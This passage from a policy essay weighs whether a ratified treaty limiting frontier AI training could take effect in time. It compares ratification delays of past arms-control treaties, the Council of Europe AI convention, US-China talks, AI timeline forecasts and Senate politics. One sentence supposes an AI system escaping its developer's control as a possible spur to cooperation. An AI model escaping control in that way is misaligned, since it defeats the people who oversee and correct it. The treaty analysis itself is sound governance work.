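Most of New START's 3,209 days were time allowed for reducing existing forces. A ban on new activity doesn't need that time, because a government can stop building or testing without dismantling anything. Under SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to start building any new launchers for land-based long-range missiles after 1 July 1972, three months before the agreement entered into force. When Bill Clinton backed a complete test ban in August 1995, he said it would prohibit every nuclear explosion "immediately upon entry into force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Soviet-CIS Nuclear Relations*.

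A limit on training AI models would mostly resemble a test ban. If a treaty prohibited training runs above a certain amount of computation, developers could comply on the first day by stopping any such runs in progress and not starting new ones.

A cap on computing power at the level countries already have would be a freeze, like the one in SALT I. A lower cap would require them to shut down or remove chips, which is closer to START I. Switching off a data centre is much quicker than destroying a missile silo but also much easier to reverse, so inspectors might have to keep checking for years.

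A ban that applies at once can still be hard to verify. Because the INF Treaty still allowed the SS-25, which looked much like the banned SS-20, the United States obtained the right to keep inspectors at the factory gates for up to 13 years. AI would probably be harder to monitor, because the same chips can run permitted and prohibited work. Wan and colleagues describe a related problem with military AI. Developers can build it on civilian hardware, and its purpose can change from logistics to choosing targets. SALT II's negotiators had similar trouble with cruise missiles, and negotiators of an AI treaty would have no equivalent of START I to copy.

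The lag also weakens a ban on new activity more than it weakens a cut. A missile built while Ukraine was delaying START I's entry into force still counted towards the treaty's limits once they applied. An AI model trained while a training limit awaited ratification would remain available afterwards, unless the treaty also restricted existing models.

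## AI agreements so far and the start dates they set

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its binding Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention had not entered into force by 5 December 2026, 821 days later. The NPT entered into force 612 days after it opened for signature, although it needed 43 ratifications and the convention needs only five.

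### One ratification out of five

Article 30 of the convention, as printed in the Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad, *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, 2024), requires ratification by five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends, so the total wait is between three and four months, depending on when in the month the fifth ratification arrives. If five governments had ratified on the opening day, the convention would have started on 1 January 2025, 118 days later.

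On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification for the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights. The EU had deposited that ratification on 15 May. The convention needed four more, including three from members of the Council of Europe, because the EU is not a member. If all four arrive in December 2026, the convention will enter into force on 1 April 2027, 938 days after it opened for signature.

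Several websites wrongly report that the convention is already in force. In an update dated August 2025 to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024), Werner wrote that enough countries had ratified it, including Britain, France and Norway, and that it would enter into force on 1 November 2025. According to the register, Britain and Norway have signed but not ratified, and France has done neither.

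The register can run a few weeks behind. Its change log shows that it added Bosnia and Herzegovina's signature a month after the country signed. But even if the register had missed four ratifications in late September, the waiting period means the convention could not start before 1 January 2027. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), published that September, calls the EU the convention's "first Party", which is slightly premature.

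The convention needs five ratifications and has 21 signatories, but the EU has ruled out many of the likeliest candidates. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) concludes that the convention overlaps so heavily with EU law that it falls within the EU's exclusive powers, and that only the EU should join. Under this decision, none of the 27 EU countries, all of which belong to the Council of Europe, will ratify. That leaves 19 Council of Europe members that could supply the three ratifications required from members. Fifteen of them have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

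As a fallback, if the EU fails to get 27 votes in the conference that will oversee the convention, the European Commission should propose letting the member countries join as well. But the conference adopts its voting rules only after the convention enters into force, so the fallback can't help bring that about.

Some of the remaining ratifications may be far off. Switzerland, for example, signed in March 2025, and its government intends to bring the convention into Swiss law. According to *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* (Burkhalter, 2026), the justice ministry had until the end of 2026 to prepare a draft for public consultation. Parliament would consider the matter after that.

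### How the EU spent 617 days

The EU's single ratification took five days longer than the NPT's entry into force. The time to each step in the table runs from the day of signature.

| Step | Date | Day |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes signing | 26 June 2024 | −71 |
| Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, authorises signature | 28 August 2024 | −8 |
| EU signs | 5 September 2024 | 0 |
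| Commission proposes ratifying | 3 June 2025 | 271 |
| Council starts a written procedure to request the European Parliament's consent | 23 July 2025 | 321 |
| Parliament consents | 11 March 2026 | 552 |
| Council approves ratification | 21 April 2026 | 593 |
| EU deposits its ratification | 15 May 2026 | 617 |

The longest step was the first after signature, when the Commission took almost nine months to send the Council its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). Parliament then voted 231 days after the Council began its written procedure.

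Neither a need for new legislation nor strong opposition explains the delay. The EU adopted its AI Act, a general law on AI systems, in June 2024, before it signed the convention. The Council's decision requires the EU to carry out the convention exclusively through that act and other EU law. Parliament voted 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Excluding abstentions, 82 percent of votes were in favor.

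A lack of urgency is the likelier reason. The AI Act was law whether or not the EU ratified, and four more ratifications were missing, so the EU lost little by waiting. It had moved much faster on signing, which took place in Vilnius only 71 days after the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024). Signing was simpler because it didn't need Parliament's consent, but the ceremony also gave officials a deadline, and ratification had none.

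### What the convention covers

Parties to the convention undertake to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention would not limit the development of frontier AI, so it is not an AI treaty in the sense used here. Parties must apply its principles to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". The EU and Norway have chosen to apply the principles, and Ukraine has chosen other measures.

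Article 3 excludes most of the activities that a limit on frontier AI would need to cover. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company training a very capable model would therefore mostly fall outside the convention until it released the model.

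The convention's nearest thing to a limit is Article 16, which requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but leaves the decision to that party. The same article calls for testing before a system's first use "where appropriate". The convention sets no cap on computing power or on what a model can do, and it creates no international inspectorate. Parties oversee their own compliance and report to a conference within two years of joining.

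Governments could in principle add stricter rules later, since the preamble describes the convention as a framework that further agreements may supplement. Amending the convention would be slow because Article 28 requires every party to accept an amendment, which then takes effect 30 days later. This gives each party a veto. A separate agreement would avoid that veto but would need its own ratifications.

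Onderco and Vignoli's results suggest that this treaty's undemanding terms should have sped up ratification, but that its lack of precise rules and outside inspectors should have slowed it down. The case shows that a low threshold and modest obligations are not enough to produce a quick start. It is weaker evidence about a stricter treaty that governments believed they urgently needed, because few governments seem to have felt that way about this one.

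### The steps of 2026 that need no ratification

Governments took several other steps in the autumn of 2026. None of them needs ratification, and none is an AI treaty.

| Step | Date | Who agreed | What they undertook | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel and "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | September 2026 | United States and China | To alert each other to serious AI incidents and discuss risks and benefits | Next meeting by November 2026 |
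| Shenzhen understanding | November 2026 | United States and China | To keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | None announced |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | To allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents | None |
| Mandate on autonomous weapons | 21 November 2026 | Governments at a UN arms conference | To have experts draft international rules | About November 2028 |
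| UN Secretary-General's call | 23 November 2026 | Nobody yet | A global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight | November 2027 |

The American and Chinese governments moved quickly by the standards of arms control. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start official talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. About four months later, at their summit in Washington, they agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not mean that the talks are only about systems far beyond human ability.)

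The United States and China had settled much less than a treaty would require. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would tell the other. The INF Treaty's negotiators, by contrast, had to settle which missile canisters an inspector could X-ray. Both governments confirmed the channel, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The analysts it cites still thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

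Neither government promised to stop or slow anything. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The plans for the next meeting were also about exchanging information. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

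After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the understanding Joe Biden and Xi reached in Lima in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could describe an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds or one who spends a day checking it.

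Such arrangements can start at once, but they can also end without the formal notice that leaving New START required. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The two governments then went more than two years without official talks on AI, according to Xiao.

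The signatories of the Paris Call include France, Canada and several leading AI developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did the United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most for a limit on frontier AI. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

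### Target dates at the United Nations

The two UN initiatives set deadlines for writing a text. On 23 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can't oblige them to. If they met his deadline and chose to make the framework a treaty, they would still have to sign and ratify it.

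Work on autonomous weapons is further along, because governments have agreed to begin drafting. That took 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. A treaty that the experts finished on time and governments opened for signature at once would enter into force in July 2031 if it took 966 days, as the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons did.

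### Who would have to join a stricter treaty

Researchers have proposed agreements that would restrict frontier AI development directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training, ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and verify compliance partly by tracking AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

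An agreement like this can't work without both the United States and China, so each would have a veto in practice, even if the entry-into-force clause named neither. A numerical threshold could bring the agreement into force sooner among other states, as it did for the CWC. But the CWC's first parties could at least begin destroying their own weapons, while a training limit without the United States and China would not cover most of the training it was meant to stop.

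*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty instead. Developers whose models exceeded a computing-power threshold would face audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable. Governments that disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous might find this easier to ratify than an immediate halt, because developers would have to pause only if the institutes ordered it.

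The condition also lets the treaty take effect before its strictest obligation does. Governments could ratify early, so that the institutes had the power to order a pause before one was needed. If governments waited for clear evidence of danger before ratifying, the institutes could not order a pause until the treaty took effect, even though the evidence already justified one.

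## Could a ratified AI treaty bind in time?

A treaty limiting AI would have to take effect before developers build the systems it prohibits. Forecasts of when they could build them range from early 2027 to well past 2050. Past treaties suggest that an AI treaty could take effect in time if the latest forecasts are right, but probably not if the earliest are.

### When very capable AI might arrive

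Several short forecasts became shorter in November 2026, after METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

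Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Their separate methods produce dates for it ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

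The same group had said in August that its timelines had hardly changed (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. So his estimate moved by about a year in under three months, and new evidence could move it again in either direction.

Other short-timeline forecasts are a little later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that there are many sceptics. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gave at least a 60 percent chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

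OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). This is a company target, and the system would work under human supervision, so reaching it would not necessarily mean that AI could do research alone. By its own measurements, OpenAI met its previous target, an automated "research intern" by September 2026. The company also admitted that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, Fortune (2026) reported. (Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same.)

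*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May, gives a much longer timeline. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

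Part of the gap comes from definitions. The survey asked about a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all the useful work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI might automate AI research well before that. The survey came before METR's report, and there are signs that its panel was too cautious. The panel's median forecasts for the longest software task AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours, and METR published a result of just over three hours while the survey was still running.

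Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated it most, and experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. If the same proportions applied to OpenAI's target for an automated researcher, counting from September 2026, it would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. However, these results cover only 18 months of unusually fast progress, so they can't show who will be right about the 2030s.

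### A treaty signed on 1 July 2027

If governments signed an AI treaty on 1 July 2027, they would have 274 days to bring it into force by 31 March 2028, the end of OpenAI's target month. Of the eight core treaties, only SALT I and the INF Treaty entered into force that quickly. At New START's pace, the AI treaty would miss that date by 29 days.

| Deadline | Days available | Core eight in force by then | 95 percent interval | Five two-party | Three multilateral | Wider set of 23 |
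|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2028 | 274 | 2 (25%) | 3–65% | 2 | 0 | 4 (17%) |
| 31 December 2030 | 1,279 | 5 (63%) | 24–91% | 4 | 1 | 17 (74%) |
| 31 December 2035 | 3,105 | 6 (75%) | 35–97% | 4 | 2 | 18 (78%) |

The intervals are again based on treating the treaties as a random sample, and they are wide because there are only eight cases. Counting only the five two-party treaties raises the share for March 2028 to 40 percent but widens the interval to between 5 and 85 percent.

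The AI Futures Project's forecast allows even less time. There are 183 days from 1 July to the end of 2027, a week more than the INF Treaty took to enter into force.

The 2030 figure also includes START I, which would have entered into force only 56 days before the deadline. Moving the deadline to the start of 2030 would cut the count to four of eight. Extending the deadline from 2030 to 2035 would add only the CWC. By then the main danger is that the treaty has failed altogether, as SALT II did, which more time would not fix.

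Nobody knows which deadline is the right one, so the shares have to be combined with a forecast. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gives a 40 percent chance that the treaty must be in force by March 2028, 30 percent that the end of 2030 is soon enough, and 30 percent that the end of 2035 is. The chance that the treaty takes effect in time is then

0.4 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.625 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.51

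This estimate assumes that governments have signed. If the chance of a signature by July 2027 were 10 percent, which is also an invented figure, the overall chance of a treaty binding in time would fall to about 5 percent. Even if timely ratification were certain after signature, the overall chance would be only 10 percent, so governments' willingness to sign matters more than the delay between signature and entry into force.

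The short deadline is even harder to meet when negotiating time is included. At New START's pace, the parties would have had to open formal talks by 18 June 2026 to have a treaty in force by the end of March 2028.

### Three possible designs

How long an AI treaty would take also depends on who has to ratify it. The table groups 21 of the 23 past treaties by the design they most resemble and omits the two that mainly concerned Europe.

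| Design | Closest past treaties | In force within 274 days | Within 1,279 days | Likely slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Eight between Washington and Moscow | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | The US Senate, with China probably waiting for it |
| A few named AI powers | Five that required American, Soviet and British ratification | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Ratification by the last named state |
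| Near-universal | Eight others open to all states | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | Reaching the threshold, or a holdout if the treaty names one |

A treaty between the United States and China would need the fewest steps to enter into force and would cover most frontier development. The SALT I agreements, which included the ABM Treaty, entered into force about four months after they were signed in 1972, but SALT II, signed in 1979, never did. The comparison with Moscow is imperfect, because the Soviet Union roughly matched the United States in missiles by 1972, while *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that American AI models are about seven months ahead of China's. A limit on training could end that lead, which would give senators an objection they didn't have to the ABM Treaty.

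A treaty between the United States and China might be enough at first. Scher and colleagues, who drafted an agreement led by both countries, estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A US–China treaty would therefore have to expand, but it could begin before all the other countries had ratified it.

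The five treaties that named three powers (the Partial Test Ban, the Outer Space Treaty, the Seabed Treaty, the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention) have the best record in the table, but most of them required little of those powers. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could keep their nuclear arsenals under the NPT, and they gave up few weapons they valued when they agreed to keep nuclear weapons off the seabed. A training limit would restrict the states it named more than any others. START I, which ended up needing five ratifications, is probably a better guide to what happens when a required state has something valuable to bargain with.

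The number of states that must ratify before a treaty takes effect also matters. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers an agreement among China and the members of NATO, 33 states in all. If each state had a 90 percent chance of ratifying, as in the earlier example, the chance that all 33 would ratify is about 3 percent. If each took a year on average to become ready, the last would be ready after about four years. A treaty could include all of NATO but take effect before every member had ratified.

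Few of the near-universal treaties entered into force fast enough to meet the short deadline, but most would have met the 2030 one, partly because they could start without the most important countries. The treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons all entered into force without the United States, Russia or China. An AI treaty that did the same would not cover most frontier training. One that also required the frontier powers to ratify would be closer to the CTBT, which has still not entered into force.

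Scher and colleagues avoid much of this problem by starting with a council of the United States and China and adding members later. They expect the two countries to have enough influence to bring in nearly all the others, using sanctions if necessary. That expectation is optimistic about reluctant countries, but the plan lets the treaty enter into force before the slow work of recruiting other members.

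### The Senate elected in November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). They will decide what the Foreign Relations Committee and the full Senate take up, so a hostile chairman is less likely to hold up an AI treaty as Jesse Helms held up the CTBT. But Democrats will still be short of the 67 votes needed for consent when all 100 senators are present.

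If there were 55 Democratic senators and all of them voted for the treaty, it would need 12 Republican votes. New START got 13 and the CTBT got four.

In September 2026, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote to President Trump urging a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use advanced AI, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They asked him to consider a mutual pause in development, called for technical ways to check compliance, and cited the US–Soviet nuclear agreements as a precedent. Seventeen votes are about a quarter of the 67 a treaty needs, and asking a president to negotiate is easier than voting for the text he brings back.

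Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, pressed Trump to restrict China's access to American AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, unveiled a bill to permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A domestic ban wouldn't need other countries to ratify it, but it wouldn't bind China.

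The president is the larger obstacle. Despite the new dialogue with China, Trump has continued to stress the AI race. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters that September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Analysts told ABC News that substantial cooperation was unlikely soon. One of them, Sarah Kreps, who co-wrote the work on the ratification premium, said both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had also declared AI valuable for global competition, which made aggressive joint action very difficult.

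If Trump did sign a treaty, his hawkish reputation would probably help it in the Senate, for the reasons Kreps and her colleagues give. A treaty he wanted could attract Republicans who would reject the same text from a Democratic president, along with many of the Democrats who have been asking for a treaty. So consent looks achievable if a treaty reaches the Senate, which is currently unlikely.

An AI treaty signed on 1 July 2027 would reach its Senate vote on 19 December if it moved as fast as the INF Treaty, or on 15 March 2028 if it moved as fast as New START. A delay of only a few more months would push the vote into the presidential campaign, as happened with the NPT and the CWC.

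### What could change the pace

Alarm after a serious AI incident could make governments move faster. The Partial Test Ban, the fastest treaty in the wider record, followed the Cuban Missile Crisis by less than a year. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or more. He and the Soviet leader had seen how badly things could go. Their governments had also already been discussing a test ban for years.

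But the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan also alarmed senators, and the first delayed one treaty while the second ended another's chances. Senators feared the Soviet Union after those invasions, whereas the fear after the Cuban missile crisis was largely of nuclear war itself. An AI system that escaped its developer's control might make Washington and Beijing more willing to cooperate. But if Americans blamed the Chinese government for an AI-assisted cyberattack, senators would probably trust its signature less.

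Fear of AI was already fairly high when Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026. ABC News reported that an Anthropic researcher had just resigned over safety and that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had announced they were slowing parts of their work. The summit still produced a dialogue but no limit on AI development. A warning may not be enough to produce a limit unless it changes what the leaders themselves want.

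A shared deadline could help too. The Moscow summit of 1988 and the CWC's start date both gave the Senate a reason to finish. For an AI treaty, a planned summit, or an agreed date after which training above a certain size must stop, would probably work better as a deadline than the expected arrival of dangerous AI. Nobody knows when that will be and the estimates keep changing, so a senator could reasonably ask why the Senate should hurry to meet a date that forecasters revised by a year in one autumn.

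The treaty could also be short. Negotiators initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty ten days after their final talks opened. They could move that quickly partly because it left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify from a distance. An AI treaty might likewise prohibit the largest training runs in a page or two and leave the rest for later.

But the rest includes most of the verification. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Intelligence agencies and police would help locate existing chips. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips at first, because tamper-resistant controls built into them still need development. Any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in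 a monitored facility.

The United States and China have never tested a system for verifying an AI treaty on each other. Senators found problems even with the INF Treaty's inspection rules. A joint trial at a few data centres before signature might save time later, like the 1988 measurements that helped get the Threshold Test Ban Treaty ratified.

Negotiators could also argue over how the treaty would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* looked at the termination rules of several earlier agreements, including START I, the NPT and the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found no conditions for ending the whole treaty because its purpose had been met. An AI treaty might need such conditions, since many governments would want to resume development once it was safe. The paper recommends giving a new organisation a fixed period to work them out. That would shorten the initial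 text, though senators might dislike approving a treaty before those conditions were known.

Commercial opposition would probably be stronger than it was for the CWC. In 1996 American officials could warn that chemical companies would lose sales if the United States stayed outside the convention, whereas with a limit on AI training, the losses would come from joining. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and prevent some beneficial uses of AI. Their limit of 10²⁴ operations would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025 that took about four times as many to train.

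The companies might not all oppose a treaty. Those that have already slowed down have a reason to want their competitors, including Chinese ones, to do the same. But investors and chipmakers could lose a lot, and 34 senators are enough to block a treaty.

Party polarisation also makes approval harder, though perhaps less so under this president than under a Democrat. Another risk is that AI safety becomes a Democratic cause. No Republicans signed the September letter, and Republican candidates in 2028 could make an AI treaty with China a campaign issue.

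Most of these difficulties would hinder an AI treaty before signature, so far fewer proposals would be signed. Governments that had already agreed on inspections, limits and exit terms would have removed several causes of a long ratification fight. A signed AI treaty might therefore enter into force somewhat faster than the typical past treaty, particularly if a recent scare had persuaded governments to sign.

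### Whether past treaties are a fair guide

Eight cases are too few to support a precise probability, and the wider set helps only a little. Four of its 23 treaties were in force within 274 days, which gives an interval of about 5 to 39 percent, but the set is less relevant because it covers subjects as different as landmines and outer space. Both sets suggest that entry into force by March 2028 is unlikely, since no more than a quarter of the treaties in either set met that deadline. The small sample matters more for 2030 and 2035, where the plausible range runs from likely failure to near-certain success.

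A second difficulty is that leaders usually sign treaties they expect their legislatures to approve. The measured lags therefore come from treaties that already seemed likely to be approved, and it would be a mistake to apply them to an AI treaty that is only a proposal. They are more useful for one that a president has signed, because that president probably expected approval too. But leaders can misjudge their legislatures or sign without enough votes, as Carter did with SALT II. A president frightened by a new AI system might also sign without enough votes, and the treaty would then be less likely to be ratified than the record suggests.

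The best argument against relying on past delays is that delay used to do little harm. While the Senate considered the ABM Treaty, both governments had agreed to give notice before doing anything it prohibited. Ukraine was already sending warheads to Russia before START I took effect. Governments that could safely wait may have taken longer than they needed, so their delays don't establish the shortest time possible.

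The steps can go faster. The Partial Test Ban went from signature through the Senate committee in 29 days, the ABM Treaty went from committee approval to a vote in 13, and the INF Treaty entered into force five days after consent. Together, these steps add up to 47 days. China's Standing Committee could keep to roughly the same schedule. No treaty in the record matched the fastest time at every step, but the Partial Test Ban came close, at 66 days in total. A treaty signed on 1 July 2027 could be legally binding by the autumn.

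However, past governments didn't always hurry when delay had a visible downside. The gap in inspections did little to speed New START through the Senate or the Duma, and when START II's deadline approached, the two governments postponed it. Governments might act faster against a much greater danger, but only if the people whose votes are needed believe in it. Many of them may not, because AI forecasts are as far apart as 2027 and 2050.

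### How much a lasting treaty is worth waiting for

The slow American procedure may also produce commitments that last longer. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* used survival analysis to compare how long all 7,966 treaties and executive agreements listed in the US government's *Treaties in Force* series from 1982 to 2012 stayed in force. Agreements approved by the Senate as treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after controlling for other factors that might affect durability.

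Nyarko attributes the difference to the political difficulty of getting the Senate's consent. A president will usually accept that difficulty only for a promise he takes seriously, so the other government can take the choice of a treaty as a sign that the commitment is strong. This would matter to China, which has to worry about the next American president as well as the current one.

The finding supports using a treaty for a limit that might have to last for decades, as Scher and colleagues think theirs might. It gives less reason to expect that a treaty would make a weak commitment last. If treaties last because presidents choose them for their most serious promises, some of their durability comes from that choice and not from the procedure. Nyarko also measures time in force, not compliance, and New START stayed in force for three years after Russia suspended its participation. Most of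 the agreements in his data are far more routine than an AI treaty would be. An AI treaty might also be easy to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends allowing withdrawal on four months' notice, slightly less time than the fastest of the core eight took to enter into force.

The value of durability depends on the deadline. Suppose an executive agreement binds on the day it is signed and then has a 15 percent chance of ending each year, while a treaty, once in force, has a 5 percent chance. Both rates are invented. If both agreements were signed on 1 July 2027, the executive agreement would have an 89 percent chance of being in force on 31 March 2028, and the treaty would have about a 25 percent chance, based on the core eight. Ten years after signing, the executive agreement's chance would have fallen to 20 percent. The treaty's would be 47 percent, assuming a 75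 percent chance that it took effect and nine years in force if it did.

On these numbers, the treaty is the better way to keep a limit in place through the 2030s but a poor way to impose one by March 2028. Governments could get some speed and some durability by starting with an executive agreement, or by applying the treaty provisionally, while ratification continued. Such an arrangement might reduce the pressure to ratify, as may have happened when the SALT limits held for years without SALT II in force. But if the short forecasts are right, waiting for the Senate without one would leave developers unrestricted during the months when a limit mattered most.
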